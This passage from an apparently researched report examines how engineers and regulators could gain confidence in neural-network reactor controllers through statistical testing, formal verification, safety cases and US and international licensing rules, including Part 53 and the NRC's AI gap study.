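Even independent simulated demands can omit conditions that occur in the real plant. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 involves a condition missing from the simulator, and the controller always fails in that condition. The controller could pass 30,000 simulated tests, which would seem to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, even though its true rate was at least ten times that. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, says that even the most detailed simulations contain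 simplifications, and that engineers have little understanding of how small differences in the data affect a trained model. Holding back part of the training data for testing doesn't solve this, because both parts have the same gaps.

Rare conditions are hard to test adequately even if the simulator includes them. If a sensor is stuck in one demand in 1,000, a representative set of 30,000 tests contains about 30 with a stuck sensor. Even if the controller passes all 30, its failure rate with a stuck sensor could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Engineers can run many more tests with a stuck sensor, but to calculate an overall failure rate they then need to know how often each condition occurs in the plant.

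Conventional software needs fewer tests because engineers can read the program. If it closes a valve above 300 degrees, they test temperatures just below, at and just above 300, and can reasonably assume that it behaves the same way at 250 as at 260. Adelard warns that this assumption may not hold for a trained network, which can have defects far from any boundary that a tester would think to check. Testing every combination of inputs is impractical because even ten readings with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second.

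### Evidence after retraining

When engineers change conventional software, they can usually trace which functions the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. But retraining a network can change its output for any input, including inputs unrelated to the new data. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can matter. It concludes that almost any change to training is likely to require complete revalidation, which means restarting the count *n* in the testing rule from zero.

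When engineers replace a learned controller with a new version, they can reuse the simulator and the test programme, so repeating the simulated tests may take only weeks. But they can't count the old version's time in service towards the new one. A later interview reported that a new version of the Yokkaichi controller went into use in April 2022. If so, the 35-day trial earlier that year is direct evidence only about the previous version.

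Retraining a controller until it passes also weakens the result. A controller that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests by luck. If engineers try 20 versions that are all equally flawed, with new tests for each, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Using the same tests for each version is worse, because the engineers may fit the controller to them. A fair record of the testing would therefore include the versions that failed.

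Evidence that a controller is safe can also go out of date even if its software doesn't change. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that AI models may gradually become less accurate as conditions change. For example, a controller might fail on one easy demand in 100,000 and one hard demand in 1,000. If 1 per cent of demands are hard, it fails about once in 50,000 demands. If ageing equipment raises the share of hard demands to 10 per cent, the same controller fails about once in 9,000.

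### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover a whole range of inputs at once. Following the definition in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), engineers choose a set of permitted inputs *X* and a set of unsafe outputs *U*, then try to prove that the network *f* satisfies

*f*(*x*) ∉ *U* for every *x* in *X*

For a reactor with control drums, *X* could be every power reading from 102 to 110 per cent, combined with every permitted target and drum angle. *U* could be any command that turns the drums outwards. A proof would then guarantee that the controller never uses the drums to add reactivity when its power reading is in that range, a guarantee that no number of tests could provide.

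*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) describes a common verification method, in which a tool starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of possible values layer by layer, through to the network's output. These calculated ranges can be too wide. For example, if two neurons both output *x* and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But if the tool keeps only the range of each neuron, say 0 to 1, it calculates that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Such overestimates can make a safe network fail the check, but they can't make an unsafe one pass.

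Dividing the inputs into smaller pieces makes the ranges more accurate but takes more computing time. The simplest Holos-Quad controller has four inputs: two power readings, a target and one drum angle. Splitting each into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces, which would take ten seconds to check if each took a thousandth of a second. The version that commands eight drums separately has eleven inputs and therefore 100 billion pieces, which would take about three years. Better tools divide the inputs only where they need to, so they are often much faster. But *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method avoids very long computing times in the worst cases.

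A pass or fail result also doesn't distinguish a network that gives an unsafe command for one rare input from one that gives unsafe commands half the time. *Designing Control Barrier Function* therefore maps the regions where unsafe commands may occur, so that a separate safeguard can keep the system out of them.

### Adding the plant to the proof

Even if every command is acceptable by itself, a series of commands can take the plant somewhere dangerous. To rule this out, engineers have to combine the network *N* with a plant model *P*:

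*u*ₖ = *N*(*x*ₖ₋₁)

*x*ₖ = *P*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ)

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *u* is the command and *k* counts the control periods. The tool takes a set of possible starting states and calculates every command the network could give, then every state the plant could reach one period later. It repeats this for as many periods as the engineers choose. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model for that length of time.

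If a controller acts every second, a proof that covers 60 control periods covers one minute of operation, while xenon levels change over hours. Engineers can sometimes extend such a proof indefinitely by showing that the plant always returns to one of the starting states the proof covers. This is difficult because the calculation overestimates the set of states the plant could reach, and the overestimates accumulate. If each period made the set 5 per cent too wide, after a minute the set would be nearly 19 times its true width. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reduces this accumulation by tracking how the plant's variables depend on one another from one period to the next.

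Network size still severely limits such proofs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that they are practical for networks with hundreds of neurons, but that directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. A common default in reinforcement learning software is two layers of 64 neurons, so a controller for one motor may be small enough. The 360-million-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained is far too large. In the motion-planning paper, a large model proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it. A reactor could use the same arrangement for changes in power, but the owner would still have to show that the large model's plan was sensible.

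Developers can also make a network easier to prove safe by preparing for the proof during training. They usually verify a network after training, when a fault may be hard to correct. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) instead includes the verification calculation in every round of training, which steers the network towards behaviour that a tool can prove safe.

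Researchers have begun to study verification for real industrial equipment. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (Lopez Miguel, Fernandez Adiego and Ghawash, 2023) examines the verification of a neural network for a cooling installation at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Reactor examples are simpler. *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang) combines an exact analysis of the network with a linear plant model, and one of its two test cases is a reactor with rods. A linear model is accurate only near one operating point, because it assumes that a given rod movement always has the same effect on power, while in a real reactor the effect is proportional to the power at the time.

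A correct proof can give engineers dangerous false confidence if it assumes a model that doesn't match the real plant. For example, consider a controller that corrects the whole error in power every second. Engineers could prove that it works with up-to-date readings, but if the plant's readings are one second old, the same controller makes power swing indefinitely.

Engineers can guard against this by proving safety for a range of delays, rod strengths and sensor errors, although a wider range makes the proof harder. They still can't cover an effect they don't know about. A proof based on the design documents for the Chernobyl reactor would have wrongly assumed that steam reduced reactivity.

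Retraining a controller invalidates a proof as well as a test record, because the proof applies only to one exact set of network parameters. But repeating the proof for a small network may take only hours of computing, and it doesn't require waiting for the plant to meet rare conditions again.

### Confidence estimates and explanations

Adelard advises against treating a network's confidence estimate as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Engineers could test whether "99.99 per cent confident" is accurate, but they would need to check about 30,000 outputs with that rating and find no errors, so the estimate does not avoid the need for extensive testing.

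A statistical method called conformal prediction has a firmer basis. It uses past errors to calculate a range that should contain a chosen share of future results if future data resemble past data. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement* points out that feedback control often breaks this condition. One reason is that a controller's commands affect the plant's later states, so a new controller can produce states that are rare in the old data.

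Explanation tools are more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. In an example from Adelard, a network meant to find abnormalities in medical scans could learn to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases. A tool that highlighted the influential part of the image could expose this. A similar tool could show that a leak detector relied almost entirely on whether a valve had received a signal to close, the information that misled operators at Three Mile Island. But if a tool finds nothing suspicious, that is only weak evidence that the network has no faults, because according to Adelard, current tools can't give a meaningful account of why a complex network produced an output.

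Bye doesn't expect engineers to be able to explain a network's inner workings, but thinks a system might be able to give users reasons for its conclusions. Those reasons could help an operator question a diagnosis, even if they added little evidence of how often the system's diagnoses are wrong.

### Two kinds of safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims that support it below, and evidence such as a test record, a proof or a wiring diagram at the end of each branch. The drawing makes some mistakes easy to see, such as using a controller's test results to support the claim that the shutdown system will work whatever the controller does.

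Winther and Fredriksen distinguish "safe AI" from the "safe use" of AI. Safe AI means that the learned component is itself reliable, and the evidence for this comes from training data, tests and proofs. Safe use means that other equipment keeps the plant safe when the component fails. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software.

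In one of Winther and Fredriksen's designs, the plant keeps its existing controller and its independent safety system. A monitor switches between the learned controller and the existing one, as in runtime assurance. The switching is only meant to prevent needless shutdowns, because the safety system prevents accidents. In a plant without an independent safety system, the switching would have to prevent accidents, so the owner would also have to show that it happens in time and that the learned software can't interfere with it.

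An independent protection system greatly reduces the evidence needed about the controller. Suppose an owner wants control and protection to fail together less than once in a million years. If the protection system isn't counted, supporting that target would take about three million years of operation without a controller failure. If the protection system fails on one demand in 100,000, the controller can cause one demand every ten years and still meet the target. Thirty years of operation without such a demand would support that rate, and ten similar reactors running the same version could accumulate those years in three.

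This saving depends on the controller and the protection system failing independently, since even a small share of common causes can make joint failure much more likely. It also depends on the protection system's own failure rate. If engineers estimated that rate from the demands conventional faults produce, it may not apply to a learned controller that moves rods, valves and pumps in unusual combinations.

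The owner also needs a complete list of the ways the learned software can affect the plant. This is practical for a controller that moves one valve within a fixed range. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 combinations, and if each command sets all ten, there are about a billion possible sequences of three commands. Adelard doubts that anyone could list every action of a system with significant autonomy. The list must also include indirect effects. A diagnostic program with no connection to the shutdown system can still affect safety if operators act on its reports, and Bye asks whether plants may have other hidden links of this kind.

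With a complete list, engineers can replace the learned controller in a simulator with a program that sends the most harmful commands it can find within the permitted range. The results don't depend on what the network has learned, so they remain valid after retraining. For the same reason, Winther and Fredriksen think a controller could safely keep learning in service. Adelard would allow this only if the plant could tolerate anything the controller might learn to do.

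Even if the plant can safely tolerate every command a learned controller might give, the owner still has to show that the controller is better than a conventional one. Adelard points out that a random number generator with safe limits on its output would be just as tolerable. Adelard also accepts in principle that some risk from AI may be justified if it removes a larger one, for instance by keeping workers away from radiation. But comparing the two risks requires an estimate of how often the AI fails, which is hard to get by testing.

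A safe-use argument is easiest to apply to design work, because engineers can check each proposal before anyone acts on it. A program that suggests 100 fuel arrangements is useful even if 99 are bad, as long as the checks reliably reject the bad ones. Grosvenor and colleagues apply this principle to a planned digital twin of a microreactor. Learned models rank the options, and the final choice is based on validated physics calculations. For a new kind of reactor, however, there may be few measurements to validate those calculations against.

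A safe-use argument must also limit how often the controller calls on the protection system. Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary activation of a safety system mainly as a reliability problem, but for a reactor it is also a safety problem. Going from one demand in ten years to one a year makes accidents ten times as frequent, even if the protection system is unchanged. The demand rate depends on what the network has learned, so the owner has to establish it again after each retraining.

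Operating records can give early warning that a controller is less reliable than claimed. If a controller causes one demand every ten years on average, as claimed, it has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one in its first year, so a single event would not disprove the claim. The chance of two or more in that year is only about 0.5 per cent, so a second event would give the owner good reason to return to the conventional controller while engineers investigated.

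## What do nuclear regulators require of learned software?

No US rule deals specifically with learned software in a nuclear plant. The NRC applies its existing rules for digital equipment, which depend on what the software does rather than how it was developed. These rules focus on the consequences of failure, so they suit the argument that a plant should stay safe when its learned controller fails. They give much less guidance on what evidence would show that a learned component is reliable.

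### How the rules sort software

International standards sort a plant's functions by how much safety depends on them, then set requirements for the software that performs each function. The annex to the 2024 paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) lists the main standards, which come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Category | Role in safety | Typical example | Software standard |
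|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principal role in preventing or controlling an accident | Scram, start of emergency cooling | IEC 60880 |
| B | Supports category A functions | A limiter that cuts power before it reaches the scram limit | IEC 62138 |
| C | Indirect role | Monitoring that warns staff of fire or radiation | IEC 62138 |
| None | No role in the safety analysis | Scheduling turbine maintenance | Ordinary industrial standards |

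Countries sometimes put the same equipment in different categories. US rules make a simpler distinction between safety-related equipment, which has to work during the accidents designers planned for, and all other equipment. The standard IEEE 603 sets criteria for safety systems, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for digital devices.

A learned feedwater controller would usually count as non-safety equipment, but software that never runs in the plant is harder to classify. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest considering whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether someone can check its output by other means. For example, a program that proposes fuel arrangements could introduce a fault, and a program that sorts defect reports could miss one.

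A classification can also become outdated when software moves to a new job. The three regulators give the example of a computer-vision model that watches for fire in a building with no safety equipment. Moving it to a room full of safety equipment may be a bigger change than it looks, because its developers may have worked to looser standards and trained it on different conditions.

The US rules also set independence requirements for safety systems. Criterion 26 of the design criteria requires two independent systems for controlling reactivity that work on different principles, one of which must use control rods. In a pressurised water reactor the other normally uses boron, which acts more slowly, so a controller that mishandled the rods would still leave a way to shut the reactor down. NRC staff would accept a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction, like the one Purdue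 uses at PUR-1, to keep outside systems from reaching safety equipment.

### Shared faults in digital systems

The rules on common-cause failure address the problem of learned software most directly, because they assume that testing will miss some faults. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital systems, engineers generally can't test such a system fully unless its design is relatively simple. Redundant channels may fail together if they share a design, run identical software, or depend on each other in ways that engineers overlooked. Four protection channels running copies of one neural network would have the same design and identical software.

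This concern is older than digital control. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures of this kind in their designs. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy for digital systems that requires applicants to analyze each event in the plant's accident analysis in combination with each possible shared failure. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection.

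NRC guidance allows the backup to be a person using manual controls instead of an automatic system, but this helps only when operators have time to act.

Software can also act when it shouldn't. NRC staff treat an unwanted action as the start of an event, so the analysis would have to cover cases such as a shared fault making several controllers open their valves together. A learned controller needs a similar analysis of the worst commands it could give.

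The policy is more lenient than the rules for single failures in one respect. The NRC regards shared digital failures as "beyond design-basis", a term for accidents that designers considered too unlikely to analyse in full. Applicants can therefore use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones like the late scram and stuck rod in the AP1000's analysis of rod withdrawal. This leniency is easier to defend for conventional software, which engineers can review line by line, than for a trained network.

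In May 2023 the NRC expanded the policy to allow arguments based on risk. An applicant may now leave out a diverse automatic backup if a risk assessment supports the omission. The 2024 guidance implements this change and, according to an NRC notice, also covers protective measures other than diversity.

A risk argument normally needs an estimate of how often the software fails, and the three regulators know of no method for calculating this for an AI component. An applicant could avoid the estimate by assuming that the software always fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that an event requiring the software happens once in 100 years, and that without it the plant's other defences fail to prevent core damage once in 20,000 such events. The added frequency of core damage is

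0.01 × (1 / 20,000) = 0.0000005 a year

or one in two million, which is half the increase that the NRC considers very small. If the event happened every year, the result would be 50 times that threshold. The assumption therefore works only where other defences are strong or the software is rarely necessary, and in those cases the owner gains little safety from having it.

### Automatic and remote operation

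All US commercial reactors were licensed under Part 50 of the federal regulations except Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which were licensed under Part 52 (Grabaskas, 2026, *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization*). Part 50 allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls and requires one to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

Conventional controllers can still make routine adjustments under these older rules. The NRC uses the term "load following" for a plant changing its output automatically in response to outside signals about demand. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the rules do not allow this, but that an operator can still change the power by hand when the grid needs it.

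New reactors have an alternative in Part 53, an optional set of rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 permits load following, or adjusting a reactor's output to match electricity demand, if the owner has measures to stop that demand from compromising safe operation. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes these provisions as exclusive to Part 53. The Holos-Quad controllers that Tunkle and colleagues trained would perform load following, and an owner might propose a fixed limit on their commands as one of the measures. A PID controller could also follow demand under the same rule.

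Part 53 also relaxes staffing rules. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new category of plant whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. Operators of these plants work under a general licence instead of the individual licences that the older rules require. The category depends on a complete accident analysis, which is harder to do when a controller can move many parts at once.

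It is less clear whether the NRC would approve remote operation. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists it among the arrangements envisioned in Part 53, but this is a secondary summary and weak evidence.

Under the older rules, calculations of accident risk mostly supplement fixed requirements. Campbell points out in the K&L Gates article that under Part 53 they become central to deciding which equipment counts as safety equipment. If a developer assumed too low a failure rate for learned software, the calculation could put the software in a class whose requirements are too light.

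In April 2026 the NRC also released a draft of Part 57, a set of rules for licensing large numbers of reactors whose accidents would cause only low radiation doses. Some of the microreactors that developers hope to run with few staff might qualify.

### The US gap study

In June 2023 the NRC began examining whether its rules can accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, wrote the report, which the agency published in October 2024. The report covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC describes the framework as generally sufficient but says some areas may need clearer guidance.

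The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and sorted them into eight categories:

- implied manual actions
- special computations
- tests before and during first operation
- habitable conditions in control rooms under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- radiation safety support
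- training and human factors

"Implied manual actions" are tasks described in a guide on the assumption that a person will do them. Most of the regulations themselves require only that the task be done, so software could take over some of this work without breaking a rule. But the guide may also depend on the person noticing other things along the way. A technician sent to read a gauge may also see boric acid on the floor, which software reading the same gauge would miss.

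Periodic testing and monitoring, the category with the most guides, raises the same issue. If a learned monitor gradually replaced inspection rounds, the plant would lose an independent check that was assumed when the guide was written.

The guides on software for critical applications cover how companies develop, control and buy safety software. The institute judged them adequate for AI but suggested additions. Developers would need to show that they had enough data and that it represented the plant's different states. The design should also detect inputs unlike the training data, recognise abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading.

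The study found few direct conflicts with the regulations. The clearest conflicts involve calculations of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (steel's resistance to cracking). The rules for both call for physics-based models. An engineer could still use a surrogate model to find the cases that most need calculating, but not to replace the required calculation.

Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads work on its AI plan, said at a February 2025 event that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that he found it harder to say how an applicant could show that a system was explainable enough to meet them. Such flexible rules seldom forbid AI, but they don't specify how many tests an applicant should run or what to do after retraining.

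An NRC working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new regulations, reliance on general AI standards, and no change among the least preferred options. The group recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, such as a desk guide for inspectors, and start with the uses most likely to come soon.

This approach makes sense, because a document search tool and a rod controller need very different evidence. It also means that the first applicant to use a learned controller may have little guidance to follow. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers will struggle to judge whether an application is complete, and recommends that they meet early. According to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, companies at the workshop asked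 for "sandboxes", trial arrangements in which they and the NRC could work through a safety-related use together.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, so anyone looking for its guidance now has to search for both terms. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both refer to the same technologies. The new term may therefore describe something as simple as a program that sorts event reports.

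### The three-country principles and what followed

The paper that the Canadian, UK and US regulators published in September 2024 sets no requirements and is not formal guidance. If one of the three accepts an AI system, the other two can still reject it.

The paper advises starting with existing standards and looking for what they miss. For example, no standard covers AI systems that help control-room operators make decisions, but there are standards for control rooms, for software and for classifying equipment. An owner who wanted such a system would apply the standards that fit, identify the features they don't cover, and manage the remaining risk another way. One option is to use conventional equipment, to which the standards apply in full.

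How demanding the requirements are depends partly on the country. The UK sets broad safety goals and expects owners to show that they meet them. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) quotes a UK principle that requires owners to show "effective understanding and control of the hazards". The principle doesn't mention AI, but it could be hard to satisfy when using a neural network whose workings nobody can explain.

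The IAEA followed in 2025 with a report on deploying AI in the nuclear power industry. The IAEA doesn't license reactors, so national regulators still decide what to accept.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs RegLab, a project in which regulators, plant owners and technology developers work through a hypothetical application together. In the first round, they considered an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the group prepared a mock safety case and examined it over two workshops. Participants saw benefits, including earlier warning of faults and better safety margins, but thought the technical justification remained difficult.

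One discussion was about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Suppose a plant keeps its coolant 5 degrees below a limit because its temperature estimate could be wrong by that much. A learned monitor appears to reduce the uncertainty to 2 degrees, so the owner runs the plant 3 degrees hotter. If the monitor is no better than the old estimate, the coolant could now be 3 degrees above the limit. The plant's safety now depends on the monitor, even though it doesn't control any equipment, so its original classification may no longer be right.

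RegLab participants stressed diverse and redundant barriers. For decisions with serious consequences, they suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional methods. They considered explainability useful in such cases but not enough on its own. The medical experiments on biased advice support this view, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from a bad model.

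The group also asked what would happen if regulators could see live plant data. A regulator who received the same warning as the owner and did nothing might share responsibility for the result. The exercise used a mock case, so it tested the participants' reasoning and not a working system.

RegLab's report recommends a new group to write technical guidance on topics such as validation and an AI system's operating limits. Formal standards will probably take longer, since in 2024 the three regulators thought that standards for AI in nuclear plants were unlikely in the near future. General AI standards do exist, such as ISO/IEC 5338, which adds AI-specific steps to established processes for managing software from design to retirement. But Dennis reports that these standards do not readily fill the gaps that the US study found.

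The NRC is also working with the French regulator, ASNR, and the German safety organisation GRS on a method for evaluating language software in regulatory work. In the US part of the project, the software classifies reports of plant events, and experts make the final judgement. Better event reports could eventually help regulators notice a bad controller, but the project won't establish how to approve a controller for use.

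### Test reactors under the Department of Energy

Some test reactors can operate without an NRC licence if the US Department of Energy authorises them. Grabaskas outlines the department's process. The developer first submits an agreement on how it will design for safety, and the department approves it. The developer then submits preliminary design documents when the design is roughly half complete. Before the reactor runs, the department must approve a final safety analysis and technical safety requirements, which are the limits and conditions for operating it.

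Authorisation by the US Department of Energy changes who judges a reactor's safety, but a safety analysis is still needed. The department also promotes nuclear energy, a role Congress separated from regulation when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s. Its laboratories are developing autonomous control, so its test reactors are a likely place for early trials of learned controllers.

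Results from these reactors can now count towards a commercial licence. On 22 October 2026 the NRC released a final rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Defense Department. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC issued voluntary guidance on how to use such material on 23 November.

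Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. They also pointed to differences in acceptable risk and containment. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC responded by adding text confirming that safety standards stay the same and said it would still review every application independently.

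Data from a test reactor would apply only to the version of a learned controller that ran there, so a retrained network should presumably count as a design difference that the applicant has to identify.

### The dispute over speed

The new licensing routes are part of a wider effort to approve reactors faster, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 (Executive Order 14300). Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to using AI to draft licence documents and to loosening the rules.

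They argue that writing a licence application is how engineers come to understand a plant's risks and compare ways of reducing them. If software writes the text, the application may look complete even though the people responsible for the plant understand it less well. They also expect reviewers to miss small errors in fluent drafts because of automation bias. Checking a draft thoroughly enough to catch these errors could, they think, take longer than writing it.

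Developers and laboratories reply that experts check the output. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily that AI cuts the time his team spends on drafting and leaves more time for developing and testing safety measures. Laura de Sousa Oliveira at the University of Wyoming has her group run AI tools on calculations whose answers the group already knows. She also wants her students to learn the calculations without AI, which partly addresses the concern about lost understanding.

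Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is dated. They cite factual tests of models such as GPT-4o, and newer models are much more capable. They also cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but it used tools from early 2025. But their point about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy, because even a perfect draft wouldn't teach engineers what they would have learned by writing it. This point applies most strongly to the safety analysis itself. Converting a finished analysis into the format of a licence application, as in the Gordian trial, seems much less likely to weaken anyone's understanding of the plant.

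The replies are weaker on how well expert review works. Testing a program on known answers shows whether it can do familiar calculations, but not whether a tired reviewer will notice that a hazard is missing from page 150 of a draft. Both sides could learn more by comparing how many errors remain after review in drafts written with and without AI.

In their discussion of the rules, Guerra and Khlaaf mainly defend two principles of radiation protection. One is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. The other is ALARA, which requires owners to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both, and Campbell notes that the final version of Part 53 no longer uses the term ALARA. The NRC considers its general radiation protection standards sufficient.

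These principles concern radiation, not software, so they affect learned control only indirectly. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that lower estimates of harm would make weaker safety barriers easier to justify. That would matter for learned controllers, because the case for using them depends largely on those barriers.

Supporters of faster licensing describe the traditional routes as slow and expensive, and even a safely designed reactor provides no electricity while it is delayed. But faster reviews need capable reviewers, and the NRC is losing staff at an unusual rate. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts to which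 staff had presented the AI gap study two years earlier.
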